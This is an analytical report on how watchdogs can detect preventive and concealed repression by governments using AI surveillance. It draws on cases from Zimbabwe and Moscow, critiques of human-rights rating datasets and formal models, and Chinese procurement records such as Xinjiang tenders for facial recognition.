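# Detecting AI-enabled repression that leaves few visible traces

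## What repression is and what traces it leaves

Political repression is the use of state power to stop people from opposing a government. It includes shootings, beatings, mass arrests and the closing of newspapers, but also quieter measures such as surveillance, warnings and the detention of a few organisers. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) for these quieter measures, with software that can recognise faces in camera footage, read messages and rank people by how threatening they seem.

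In this report, a watchdog is anyone outside the repressing body who tries to document repression, such as a rights group, a journalist, an academic, a UN body or a forensic laboratory. Watchdogs work from traces, which are records or events from which an outsider can infer that repression took place, such as a hospital admission, a purchase contract or a film of soldiers firing. A government that finds its opponents early has less need to shoot or jail them, so it leaves fewer of the traces that watchdogs usually count.

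### Two episodes in Zimbabwe

Early in 2011, during the uprisings in North Africa, a Facebook page called for a "Million Citizen March" on 1 March against Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's leader since independence. On 19 February police raided a meeting in Harare, the capital, where people were watching a video about Egypt and Tunisia. They arrested all 46 people there, and the authorities charged 45 with treason or trying to overthrow the government, according to Human Rights Watch's *Zimbabwe* (2011). The day before the march, armed soldiers appeared in Harare and Bulawayo, according to VOA Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Government Deploys Security Forces as Protest Marches Called* (2011). By mid-morning on 1 March nobody had gathered, and parks that are normally packed were largely empty, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Zim tense over anti-Mugabe protests call* (2011).

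On 1 August 2018, people in Harare protested against a delay in the results of the presidential election. Soldiers fired live ammunition at protesters and passers-by, and six people died. Two days later, Human Rights Watch published witness accounts in *Zimbabwe* (2018), including one of a soldier shooting Sylvia Maposa in the back as she was on her way home from work. The army had ordered journalists to switch off their cameras, but enough pictures survived for people to identify alleged perpetrators, as Amnesty International noted in *Zimbabwe* (2019). The BBC showed its own footage of the violence in *Zimbabwe army used 'unjustifiable' force in post-election clashes*.

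*Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair of episodes to distinguish two forms of repression. Preventive repression stops opposition before it appears in public, through measures such as surveillance, warnings and the detention of organisers. Suppression targets dissent that has already appeared, for example by beating or arresting protesters. Preventive repression is harder to see and easier to deny, and foreign sanctions tend to follow suppression rather than prevention.

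The 2011 case is less clear than this summary suggests. Andirin and colleagues describe authorities arresting organisers after signs that the opposition planned to march, but reports from the time give this account less support. Nobody knew who ran the Facebook page, mainstream organisations kept their distance from it, and nothing in those reports connects the people at the video meeting to the march. WL Central, in *No million citizen march in #Zimbabwe, UN expresses concern over imprisonment* (2011), counted 1,292 members in the Facebook group and noted that only 15% of the country had internet access, so many people may not have heard about the march. But people avoided parks that they would normally have filled, which suggests that they had heard about it and were afraid. The government probably did prevent something, but outsiders cannot tell how large the march would have been.

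Preventive repression can be open. Zimbabwe's soldiers stood in plain view, and a threat works better when people see it. Concealed repression is repression that the state carries out and hides from the public, to varying degrees. That same February, six unidentified men raided the offices of the Youth Forum, a group that encouraged young people to register to vote. Human Rights Watch reported the raid but could say only that the men were believed to be from the Central Intelligence Organisation.

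### Five stages of repression

A government that wants to keep its opponents quiet acquires tools, collects data, selects people and acts against them. If it succeeds, its opponents stop speaking out. A Moscow case, described in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), shows what traces each stage leaves. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a detained activist. The figure held a protest banner.

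*Acquiring tools.* According to the Moscow mayor's website, the city had installed more than 3,500 cameras by May 2017. By September 2020 there were about 175,000, all with live facial recognition. Few governments disclose this so openly, but buying equipment normally involves other parties, so it leaves tenders, contracts, invoices, customs entries and suppliers' brochures.

*Collecting data.* An anti-extremism unit of the metro police found a photograph of Glukhin online, took screenshots from a public Telegram channel and obtained recordings from two stations. Its acting head later requested, in writing, twenty minutes of footage from twenty-two cameras at another station. Such collection leaves stored files, access logs and written requests, nearly all of them held by the state. The main exception is spyware, software secretly installed on a device to read its contents or record through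 it. Spyware leaves some traces on the victim's phone, which the victim can give to a laboratory.

*Selecting people.* In their report of 26 August, police stated only that "operational-search activities" had identified the man in the pictures and found his address. Selection can leave watchlists, scores, records of matched faces and orders to officers. Outsiders see these when somebody leaks them or when one ends up in a court file, but police can keep them out of the file. OVD-Info, a Russian monitoring group, describes in *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* how the authorities hide their use of facial recognition in administrative cases.

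The acting stage leaves the most evidence for outsiders: a victim who can talk, witnesses, charge sheets, judgments and, where the state uses violence, injuries and film. Officers arrested Glukhin on 30 August. A court convicted him of failing to give notice of a demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object" (the cardboard figure) and fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283.

Glukhin's arrest was suppression because he had already demonstrated. Police also use the same kind of camera for prevention. In January 2021 police in the Moscow metro stopped Georgy Malets, a photo blogger, on his way to a rally and told him that a "Face-ID" system had picked him out, as Reuters reported in *'Face control'* (2021). Police preventively detained at least 141 people in 2022, many on holidays when the authorities expected protests, according to OVD-Info data in Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping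 Putin curb dissent*. If police release such a person without charge, there is no trial or judgment to examine.

The last stage, silence, is the hardest to document because it is an absence. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 people in Zimbabwe and 32 in Uganda. The interviewees were opposition members, rights defenders, civil society leaders or journalists who had experienced surveillance or strongly suspected it. They described censoring themselves, people avoiding anyone they believed was being watched, and groups losing the trust they needed to organise. *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023) examines the same effects in Zimbabwe and suggests that people adjust their behaviour by degrees rather than simply stopping.

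Interviews of this kind show how fear affects people the state has reason to watch, but not how common that fear is, because the researchers chose participants for their experience of surveillance. A deeper problem, which Murray and colleagues take from the legal scholar Daniel Solove, is that nobody can know for certain what a person would have said or done without the surveillance. Anyone could claim this harm if their own word were enough, but stronger evidence often cannot exist.

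Fear also removes the need for visible action. Andirin and colleagues model a government that blocks any protest it judges likely enough. An opposition that knows this stops announcing protests and either plans in secret or gives up. Outsiders then see the government block few protests, however ready it is to do so.

An empty street can be a sign of protest rather than fear. On 31 March 2025, schools, businesses and public transport across Zimbabwe shut down after Blessed Geza, a former member of the ruling party, called for protests against the president. International IDEA's *Zimbabwe* (2025) classed this as the first mass protest since 2019, although most people stayed at home and police were out in unusual numbers. Harare would have looked much as it did in March 2011, but Geza declared that the absence of people was itself a protest, according to OkayAfrica's *Zimbabwe's Deserted Streets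 Tell a Story of Disillusionment*.

### Capability, use, target and harm

A watchdog may establish four things: that a system exists (capability), that somebody used it (use), whom they used it against (target), and what happened to those people (harm). When the weapon is a rifle, the same evidence usually establishes all four. A film of a soldier shooting a protester, for example, shows the weapon, the firing, the victim and the wound. In surveillance, the four occur in different offices and sometimes years apart, so each needs its own evidence.

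Capability is often the easiest thing to prove, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) discusses Turkey's growing cooperation with China against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China. It gives as an example a May 2025 contract, worth about $148,000, to supply the Istanbul police with facial recognition and similar equipment. The contract is good evidence that the police were buying the technology, but it does not show that an officer ever used it to search for a Uyghur's face.

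Proof that a system is in use does not show whom it targets. A camera network may run all day without revealing whose faces the police are looking for. A person who is targeted may suffer no further harm, or may be on a watchlist by mistake. A person or message that a system wrongly flags as a threat is called a false positive.

The inference also fails in the other direction, from harm to the use of AI. Glukhin could prove harm, since he had been fined, but the fine did not prove that the police had used facial recognition to find him. An officer might have recognised him from Telegram. The European Court of Human Rights (2023) acknowledged in its summary of the judgment that Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition or to tell him about it. The judges inferred that the police had used it from the speed of the identification, the government's failure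 to deny it or to explain how else the police had found him, and public reports of many similar cases. Russia filed observations in the case before it stopped answering the Court in March 2022, so its failure to deny the use is some evidence. The evidence is still circumstantial, and it would be weaker for a victim whom the police took months to find.

Examining many cases provides only partial evidence of facial recognition. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and concluded that the cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. In most of the cases that relied on surveillance, police used footage from the city's technology department, and only a few files directly mention a facial recognition algorithm, according to Reuters' published data. Reporters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and 28 said they understood from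 officers that facial recognition had flagged them. These accounts are fairly strong evidence that police used the technology, but they depend on what officers chose to tell the people they were detaining.

Some of the best-known digital repression may not involve AI. Harrison and Wisniak note that AI is not currently a fundamental part of Pegasus, the spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. A laboratory that finds Pegasus on a journalist's phone has good evidence that the spyware was used and who was targeted, but not that AI was involved. Harrison and Wisniak add that outsiders struggle to tell when AI is involved because technology companies disclose so little.

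### How much proof is enough

How much of this a watchdog must establish depends on who will act on its findings. Crisis24, a risk-management firm that warns travellers and businesses about unrest, typically required two "reliable, independent" sources before it issued an alert, according to documentation that Andirin and colleagues obtained. Careful news organisations apply a similar standard to a single event and require much more evidence before they allege a pattern.

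A sanctions listing needs a named person and a link between that person and the abuse. In 2020 the United States froze the assets of Anselem Sanyatwe, who had commanded the Presidential Guard Brigade during the Harare shootings. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Two Individuals for Human Rights Abuse in Zimbabwe* cites "public reports" for the deaths and "multiple sources" for the deployment of troops, and says Sanyatwe "reportedly" ordered a soldier to shoot. It also alleges that the other man listed, the security minister Owen Ncube, ordered the security services to identify, abduct and mistreat opposition supporters, but it gives no source for this. Officials may well have held more evidence than they published, but a watchdog can apparently contribute to a listing with material that would not convict anybody.

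A human-rights court judges a state, and may draw conclusions from the state's evasiveness, as in Glukhin's case. But a criminal court must decide whether a particular person is guilty, normally beyond reasonable doubt, so it would look for evidence of who fired or gave the order.

Zimbabwe's president appointed an official inquiry, the Motlanthe Commission, into the post-election violence of 1 August 2018. The commission took affidavits, held public hearings, inspected the sites and watched news footage, and few cases of repression will ever have better evidence. Its report, *Commission of Inquiry into the 1 August 2018 Post-Election Violence* (2018), blamed the opposition for inciting the riot and judged the deployment of troops lawful, but it also found that the military and police had caused all six deaths and 35 injuries. It recommended compensation and accountability. Human Rights Watch's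 *Still No Accountability for Zimbabwe's 2018 Abuses* (2026) reports that eight years after the shootings, the state had arrested nobody in the security forces and compensated nobody.

### What AI adds

AI takes over tasks that once needed people. Language models read posts and messages and pick out the critical ones. Speech recognition turns telephone calls into searchable text, and facial recognition compares a face in a crowd with the photographs in a government database. Harrison and Wisniak describe systems that rank people with "risk scores" based on their behaviour, social connections, online activity and shopping habits, and others that map who knows whom among activists. Language models also write software, so an agency with few programmers can use them to help build a program that joins its databases.

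Ranking people can reinforce errors. A person with a high score attracts more surveillance, which produces more data, and that data can seem to confirm the score. Harrison and Wisniak present this as a danger, not a measured effect. They call their paper exploratory and mix documented cases with hypothetical ones.

Where a model runs affects who can see how it is used. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can keep records of its use. A local model runs on the user's own machines, usually from published weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which anyone can download. A police force that sends intercepted messages to a hosted model gives the provider a chance to notice, but if it uses a local model, the model's developer learns nothing about it.

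Either way, the work needs compute, the processing done by computer chips. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Training, which produces a model, can take an enormous amount of compute before anyone uses the model. Inference means running a trained model on a new input, such as a face, a recorded call or a message. A single inference takes little compute, but an agency that wants to read every message in a country has to run the model again for each one.

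## Country ratings, event counts and estimates of hidden repression

People who compare repression across many countries mostly use numbers compiled by others. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into ratings, which turn written reports or experts' answers into a score, and event counts, which add up incidents. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, uses ratings from Freedom House, a non-governmental organisation, to help decide which countries qualify for its money, as Andirin and colleagues point out.

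Nearly all these numbers depend on someone having seen an abuse and reported it. Two research teams have recently tried to get around this by inferring unseen repression from things outsiders can observe.

### How ratings and event counts work

The Political Terror Scale (PTS) goes back to 1976. Its coders read the annual human-rights reports of organisations such as the US State Department and Amnesty International, and give each country a score from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most abuse. CIRIGHTS, the successor to the CIRI dataset, uses the same kind of reports but scores each type of abuse separately. CIRI's coders gave a mark from 0 to 2 for each of torture, political imprisonment, killings and disappearances. These add up to a score from 0 to 8, where 8 means the most respect for rights. In an *Appendix* on these measures, Arnon, Haschke and Park list which parts of the reports go with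 which scores.

The coders do not investigate anything themselves, so a case of torture affects either dataset only if a victim or witness told somebody, the account reached one of these organisations, and its researchers believed it and found space to include it.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based in Sweden, surveys more than 4,000 country experts online, mostly academics and other professionals. It combines their answers into indices, including one for civil liberties that runs from 0 to 1. Freedom House worked with 136 analysts and about 45 advisers on its 2025 ratings. Experts who follow a country closely may notice that people have become more careful about what they say, so these ratings are more likely to reflect preventive repression than a scale of killings and torture is. But experts cannot account for secret detentions they have not heard about.

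Titova and colleagues also worry about the experts themselves. The organisations keep the experts' names confidential to protect them, so outsiders cannot easily judge what the experts know or how they were chosen. Even a very ethical expert might overstate abuses to win attention for a neglected country. In the most closed countries, there may be no experts to survey. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative, which surveys people who actively monitor rights in each country, has no ratings for Russia or Iran.

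ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) staff use news articles and other public communications to record individual incidents, each with a date and place. Its "civilian targeting" variable covers attacks, sexual violence, abductions, forced disappearances and excessive force against protesters. GDELT, a much larger database, uses software to extract events from news text. Because event data have dates, researchers can check whether repression rose in the week of an election, which an annual rating cannot show. But both databases depend on a journalist or other source publishing something about each incident, and a police officer's quiet warning at someone's front door is rarely reported.

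The missing information sometimes emerges, but it can take decades. During Guatemala's civil war in the 1980s, experts knew that the national police made dissidents disappear, but not how many or how. The details came out years later, through a UN-mandated commission and classified police files that a human-rights organisation discovered.

### Have the standards changed?

According to the PTS and CIRI, the world's governments treated people about as badly in 2010 as they had in the late 1970s. Fariss (2014) argued in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that treatment had improved, but the scores missed it because the organisations that write the underlying reports had become stricter. They look harder for abuse, look in more places, and classify more acts as abuse. In the 1960s and early 1970s, for example, Amnesty International concentrated on political prisoners, and it did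 not document Guatemala's disappearances until 1976. The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala was far longer and more detailed in 2001 than in 1981. A coder who compares the two reports may give the later year a worse mark only because the State Department knew more.

Fariss built a statistical model to correct for this. It treats every measure as an imperfect sign of one hidden quantity, a country's respect for rights in a given year. For ratings based on annual reports, the model lets the thresholds change over time, so that "frequent torture" can mean something different in 2001 than in 1981. It holds the thresholds fixed for datasets of genocide and other mass killing, because researchers revise those datasets when new evidence appears, whereas the State Department doesn't revise its old reports. Once the model allows for changing thresholds, estimated respect for rights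 improves over time.

Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, criticised the fixed part of the model. They replaced all the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got an identical improving trend. When they let every indicator have a similar effect on the score, the improvement disappeared. Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that they had misunderstood the argument, which is about how organisations write their reports, not how academics later code them.

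That answer is fair but incomplete. The reports have clearly changed. Park, Greene and Colaresi used language-processing software on reports from three organisations and found that the organisations' categories of rights grew deeper and more complicated as information increased (summarised by Political Science Now in *How do new technologies make tracking human rights over time more complicated?*). But the random-number test is hard to answer. If replacing the torture data with random numbers doesn't affect the result, the improvement must come from the decline in mass killing, and readers learn little about torture or political imprisonment.

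Neither side of this dispute was trying to measure surveillance. Fariss deliberately excludes censorship to focus on "physical integrity" abuses such as killing, torture and imprisonment. A government that replaced its political prisons with early warnings and careful monitoring would score better on the PTS, on CIRI and in Fariss's model.

### Why fewer shootings may mean more control

Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, give a theoretical reason to expect that kind of improvement. They model a contest between an authoritarian government, which tries to stop an opposition group from organising, and the group, which tries to mobilise people. Each side chooses how much effort to make without seeing what the other has chosen. The government's expected payoff is

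1 − G(p)[1 − S(r)] − C(r,t)

where

- r is the effort the government puts into prevention;
- S(r) is the probability that this effort stops the opposition from organising, which rises with r;
- p is the effort the opposition puts into mobilising people;
- G(p) is the probability that an opposition which does manage to organise brings the government down, which rises with p;
- t is the level of digital technology;
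- C(r,t) is the cost of prevention to the government, which rises with r and falls with t.

The government values staying in power at 1 and losing it at 0. It loses power only if prevention fails, which has probability 1 − S(r), and the opposition then succeeds, which has probability G(p). The government's payoff is therefore its chance of survival, 1 − (1 − S(r))G(p), minus its spending, C(r,t). The opposition's payoff is the chance that the government falls, minus the cost of mobilising. In the model, better technology also reduces that cost, because phones and social media help people organise.

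As technology improves, the government does more to prevent mobilisation. Prevention becomes easier, and because mobilising does too, the government expects a stronger challenge and has more reason to stop it early. The opposition can organise more easily, but its effort is more likely to be wasted because the government will probably step in first. The opposition may try harder or give up, depending on which effect is larger.

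Dragu and Lupu give a simple example in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p and the two sides' costs are r²/2t and p²/2t. The best choices are r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²). When t is 1, both equal 0.5, so the opposition organises half the time and the government falls with probability 0.25. If better technology doubles t to 2, the cost of any given effort halves for both sides, but r rises to 0.8 while p falls to 0.4. The opposition then organises only one time in five, and the probability that the government falls drops to 0.08.

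At low levels of technology, by contrast, raising t from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the government's chance of falling from about 0.22 to 0.32. The chance begins to drop only once t passes about 0.58. Since t has no units outside the model, nobody can look up which side of that point a real country is on. Dragu and Lupu suggest that some tools, such as automated facial recognition, are useful to governments but of little use to opposition groups. For such tools the model has no turning point. As t rises, prevention rises, the opposition tries less hard, and the government becomes steadily safer.

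The worst violence tends to come after people have mobilised, when soldiers or police face a crowd. If prevention stops crowds from forming, there will be fewer massacres and mass arrests even though the government has more control. Dragu and Lupu suggest that this could explain part of the decline in violent abuse that Fariss found.

The model contains no data, and the increase in prevention follows partly from the assumption that technology makes prevention easier. More surprisingly, prevention increases in the model even when a technology helps only the opposition. Studies of surveillance purchases and arrests in China come closer to a test. A fall in shootings could reflect more prevention, but it could also mean that the government has become less repressive, and a count of shootings cannot separate the two.

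### Measuring prevention by whether protests are predictable

Andirin and colleagues try to separate them by asking whether outsiders can predict protests. In their model, the government blocks a protest when its probability exceeds a cutoff, which equals the cost of blocking divided by the damage the protest would do to the government. If blocking costs 2 and the damage would be 10, the cutoff is 0.2, so the government blocks any protest it thinks has more than a 20% chance of happening. The only protests that go ahead are therefore those that looked unlikely beforehand. After a march planned for March 2011 failed to happen, the Zimbabwean political scientist John Makumbe similarly predicted that the state would be "caught napping" when protest did come.

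The team defines a government's preventiveness as 1 minus the cutoff, so here it is 0.8. It measures how willing the government is to block protests, not how many it blocks.

A researcher can't tell from protest counts alone where a government's cutoff lies, meaning how likely a protest must seem before the government blocks it. Suppose a country has a protest on half of all days. Its government might block any protest that seems much more than 50% likely, while the opposition keeps trying to organise in secret. Or its government might tolerate almost every protest, while the opposition organises only half the time. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs to know what people expected before each protest, which ordinary event datasets do not record.

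Crisis24 sends security alerts to travellers and businesses, and some of these flag protests before they take place. Andirin and colleagues wrote rules to identify protests in the text of alerts from 2010–2019, covering 150 countries with at least a million people each. In the average country, analysts had flagged a little under half of protest days in advance. The researchers' index gives a country 0 for a month if the alerts flagged at least one protest a day or more before it took place, and 1 if they did not.

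A score of 0 is more informative than a score of 1. If a protest that everybody knew about went ahead, the government must have let it. A score of 1 is only an upper limit on preventiveness, because the opposition may have planned in secret. For example, a fairly relaxed government might block only protests with more than an 80% chance of happening, which makes its true preventiveness 0.2. If its opponents organise through private messages anyway, analysts will flag nothing and the country will score 1.

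To tighten the limit, the team built forecasting models that added internet searches, news coverage and social media. Their indices hardly differed from the simple one, with correlations above 0.94 in month-to-month changes. So the alerts are a good summary of what the public could have known, but they are little help with plans that only the organisers and the secret police knew about.

The alerts also have to be reasonably complete. The team first checked them against natural disasters, which instruments record whether or not a journalist is there. Crisis24 had issued a disaster alert in 89% of the months when a country had a disaster of the most severe class, compared with 38% for the closest open database, a collection of US government travel advisories. For the mildest class, the figures were 52% and 8%.

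Those results are good for disasters, but coverage is patchier for protests, which governments have more reason to hide. In Iran's large cities, Crisis24 recorded only 24% of the protests that an academic specialist had listed, although 89% of those it recorded were on the specialist's list. GDELT found 76% of the listed protests, but only about half of its entries matched a protest on the list. For Russia and China, Crisis24 was the only one of the three global sources to capture any of the protests in the specialist datasets. These gaps matter because the index counts an announced protest as prevented if there is no record of it, so a month could wrongly score 1 if a march went ahead in a town that the analysts overlooked.

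The team also compared the index with seven episodes of martial law or emergency rule. In Bahrain in 2011, it rose during martial law even though protests and clashes continued. In Thailand, it stayed high in some months after martial law formally ended in April 2015, which fits accounts from the time that restrictions remained. Across the seven episodes, the index rose by an average of 0.37 in the six months after repression increased in practice, much more than chance would explain. When the team used the official dates instead, the rise was 0.15, which could have been chance. The larger figure depends on the researchers' judgement of when repression increased, although they published their reasons.

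The Thai case also shows a weakness in the index, because a single announced protest is enough to bring the score to 0. During martial law, the score fell in months when rubber farmers held planned protests. The junta presumably found the farmers less threatening than democracy activists. A government that wanted a low score could allow one harmless march a month and keep arresting other protesters.

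A bigger problem for studying AI is that the cutoff depends on the cost of blocking a protest and the damage the protest would do, not on how well the government can detect plans. Software that finds secret plans would help a government block more protests at the same cutoff, and the index would not change in a country that already scored 1. The data also stop in 2019, before Moscow had live facial recognition on all its cameras and before any police force could use today's language models to read messages. If organisers believe that software reads everything they post, more of them will plan in secret, which makes a score of 1 even harder to interpret.

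### Sanctions follow the violence

Andirin and colleagues used the index to check whether other countries respond to prevention. They combined it with a matching index of suppression, which records months when the alerts mention violence against protesters or their arrest, and with sanctions announced by the UN, the EU, the United States and other wealthy democracies. The sample was 119 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

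After a month with suppression, the chance of new sanctions over human rights or democracy rose by roughly half a percentage point, or about 79% of its usual level of about 0.65% a month. Prevention did not predict sanctions in the same month or the next. The claim that only suppression predicts sanctions is based on these results but, according to a footnote in the paper, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that suppression and prevention in the previous month had the same effect. The data fit the idea that sanctions follow visible violence but don't quite establish it.

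However, watchdogs apparently notice some of this prevention, even though governments do less about it. In preventive months with a protest, the share of Human Rights Watch alerts that mentioned matters such as police deployments, press restrictions and internet restrictions was about a third higher than usual. Crisis24's protest alerts also mentioned human-rights concerns more often.

If so, sanctions can backfire. In the model, anything that makes suppression worse for the government also makes it riskier to leave a protest unblocked, since the government may then have to suppress it. The cutoff therefore falls, and the government prevents more protests. A foreign ministry that punishes only shootings would then give governments a reason to buy better surveillance.

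Governments also seem to rely more on prevention when they have more money. When world prices for a country's commodity exports rose by 10%, which mostly benefits the government at first, its preventiveness score rose by about 4.5 percentage points on average. The team found no similar pattern for suppression. If so, governments would probably also use more prevention when software makes it cheaper.

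### Estimating what a government hides

Titova and colleagues, who include one member of the Andirin team, study concealed repression more broadly, including secret torture and killings. In their model, activists decide whether to organise. If they do, the government can give in to their demands, repress them openly, or repress them and pay to hide it. The public then decides whether to protest, but it knows that activists have organised only if it sees a concession or a crackdown.

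Open repression has a drawback for the government here, because it reveals that somebody has organised a challenge that people could join. Hidden repression avoids this. When hiding becomes easier, the government conceals some repression that it would have carried out openly, so observed repression falls. It also represses some activists whose demands it would otherwise have met, so total repression rises. An outsider who counts incidents would wrongly conclude that the government was becoming more tolerant. The opposite mistake is also possible, because observed repression can rise while the total falls if watchdogs get better at uncovering abuses.

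Brazil's military dictatorship provides some evidence that open and hidden repression can move in opposite directions. Titova and colleagues measured hidden repression from 1964 to 1979 by the number of political killings each year, as documented by Brazil's National Truth Commission in 2014. They measured open repression by the share of books submitted by Brazilian authors that the censors banned. The regime made little effort to hide its censorship, and newspapers sometimes appeared with blank spaces, poems or recipes in place of articles. The two measures had a correlation of −0.45.

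That is suggestive, but it comes from only sixteen years of data and is significant only at the weakest conventional level. Killing guerrillas and banning novels are also very different activities. The killings may have fallen because few armed opponents were left, while censorship continued for unrelated reasons.

The most ambitious part of the paper is a formula for recovering what outsiders cannot see:

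R = 1 − [(q − q′)/(1 − q)] × (probability of observed repression)

Here q is the probability the public assigns to people being better off if the activists succeed, and q′ is that probability after the public has seen the government repress activists. R runs from 0 to 1 and covers open repression, hidden repression and the silence of activists who were too afraid to organise.

An opinion survey could help to measure secret repression. A government that sometimes gives in will do so mainly to activists with popular demands, since it minds those concessions less, so the activists it represses openly will be disproportionately unpopular. People who understand this and see a crackdown conclude that its victims were probably harmful, and their opinion of activists drops from q to q′. If the government never gave in, people would learn nothing about the victims from a crackdown, and opinion would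 not change. The size of the drop therefore indicates how often the government gives in, and the formula counts everything else as repression or fear.

Suppose people think there is a 40% chance that the opposition's success would help them, that this falls to 25% after a crackdown, and that observers see repression on 20% of days. Dividing the drop of 0.15 by 0.6 gives 0.25, and multiplying that by 0.2 gives 0.05, so R is 0.95. In the model, this means that activists organised and won a concession 5% of the time, and the government repressed or deterred them the other 95%. If observers see repression on only 10% of days the following year, and opinion moves just as before, an event count would show repression falling by half, but R would rise to 0.975.

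We cannot tell from R how much of this is hidden repression and how much is fear without knowing how often activists organise. If they organised half the time in the first year, the government repressed them 45% of the time, 20% openly and 25% in secret. But outsiders cannot observe how often activists organise, because the government hides some of its repression.

Titova and colleagues applied the method to Russia for 2020–2025. They measured opinion using monthly surveys by VCIOM, a state-linked Russian pollster, which ask whether people approve of "the opposition". They measured observed repression by counting the days on which ACLED recorded state violence against civilians. Observed repression tended to rise, much as it did in the V-Dem and Freedom House ratings, but R stayed close to its maximum throughout. Titova and colleagues suggest that Russia was about as repressive in 2020 as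 in 2024, but hid more of its repression in the earlier years.

The formula would tend to give that answer almost regardless of what had happened, because opinion rarely moves far in a month and the amount subtracted from 1 is therefore usually small. Even if observers saw repression on half of all days and approval of the opposition fell from 40% to 37%, R would be 0.975. A month with no observed repression gets the maximum score of 1, which is correct only if there was repression and the government hid all of it. The model excludes governments with nothing to hide by assuming that some open repression always occurs and that somebody always has a grievance to organise around. Titova and colleagues call the Russian estimates a proof of concept, and the estimates should not count as evidence about how much repression Russia hid.

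A second version of the index counts repression only when the public thinks it would benefit from the activists' success. For Russia, this version fell over the period. But it starts from q instead of 1, so a government can improve its score by persuading people that its critics are dangerous, a common aim of propaganda.

VCIOM does not specify in its survey question which opposition it means, so some respondents may have been thinking of the tolerated parties in parliament rather than Alexei Navalny's supporters. Others may have been afraid to answer honestly, although Titova and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in authoritarian countries hide their opinions less than many scholars assume. There are also survey methods that let respondents answer sensitive questions indirectly.

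The formula is most sensitive to changes in fear after a crackdown. If people always understate their support for the opposition by about the same amount, q and q′ fall together and R barely changes. But suppose that in the first year of the example, a crackdown frightened respondents into reporting 10% support instead of 25%. The extra drop would count as evidence that the government makes more concessions, so R would fall from 0.95 to 0.90 and the government would look more lenient because it had frightened people more.

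## Purchase records, export data and counts of equipment

Purchase records show what equipment a government is acquiring, so they can reveal preparations for preventive repression that leaves no public victim. Ratings and event counts, by contrast, depend on somebody reporting a harm. A police force that wants facial recognition usually has to buy it, and many governments publish tenders (invitations to bid for a contract) and later announce who won. These notices appear whether or not the equipment harms anyone.

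Most of the research concerns China, where local agencies have bought a lot of surveillance equipment and publicly described it. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), for example, drew on about 76,000 procurement notices for surveillance technology and services from 2004 to May 2020.

### How a tender becomes evidence

Researchers first have to find the relevant notices. For *Hardwired Repression*, Kondi (2026) searched about 420,000 projects that authorities had approved in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, for those that mentioned data centres. Kondi works for C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates conflict and security. A keyword search is quick, but it misses projects whose notices use a different term.

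The next step is to work out what the buyer bought. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) did this by identifying the supplier. It matched 2,997,105 contracts from the Chinese finance ministry's procurement database for 2013–2019 with 7,837 makers of facial recognition. The list of makers came from Tianyancha, a commercial company registry, and the researchers checked it by hand. This method catches vaguely worded contracts, but it can also count contracts that didn't involve facial recognition, because the list includes Hikvision, which also sells ordinary cameras.

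A contract normally names both the buyer and the supplier. Beraja and colleagues found 28,023 contracts between these firms and public security agencies. The agencies included police, border control and "stability maintenance" offices, but also "smart city" units, which may work more on traffic than on monitoring protesters. Investigators may need a company registry to find out who owns the supplier. Kondi traced China Telecom Xinjiang, an operator of at least four Xinjiang data centres, to a state-owned parent company under US sanctions.

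Finally, researchers need to know when the equipment came into use. Contracts show when the parties signed and often when delivery is due, but neither date proves that the equipment arrived or worked. *AI-tocracy* measures a police force's stock of AI by adding up its past contracts, so the total may include systems that were not yet in use.

A contract can reveal where surveillance equipment will go and what it can do. In one of Kondi's cases, the Yanqi Vocational Technical School in Xinjiang ordered a "smart campus" in October 2024 for 796,900 yuan (about $113,000), due by March 2025. The school belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs cities, farms and companies. The order included 15 Hikvision facial recognition devices, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances. Each could store 50,000 faces, identify a person in under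 0.2 seconds, and send an alert with a photograph when a student broke a curfew or an access restriction.

This is strong evidence of what the school meant to do and to whom. Kondi writes that the technology "tracks" students in real time, but the order alone can't show that. For the dormitory attendance system, the documents list graphics cards from Nvidia and AMD as alternatives, so they don't show whose chips the supplier installed. A student's account or a photograph of a working terminal would help show whether the technology was installed and used. Kondi also warns readers not to treat the case studies as evidence of a wider trend.

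Other notices show the intended scale or location of surveillance. In August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the entire province. A July 2019 notice from a township in Guangdong, translated by ChinaFile, sets out where officials planned to put new facial recognition cameras, based on residents' likely movements and daily needs. The office that issued it was responsible for "stability maintenance" and for handling petitioners (people with complaints against officials). The buyer's identity is as important as the camera locations, because a traffic department might have chosen some of the same street corners.

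Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, combined tenders with company filings and job advertisements to study AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons. They found a 2024 purchase of two drone patrol stations and a control system for Pukou Prison in Jiangsu, and a December 2024 tender to upgrade the software that the province's prosecutors use to handle criminal cases. Neither record shows what happened to any prisoner or defendant.

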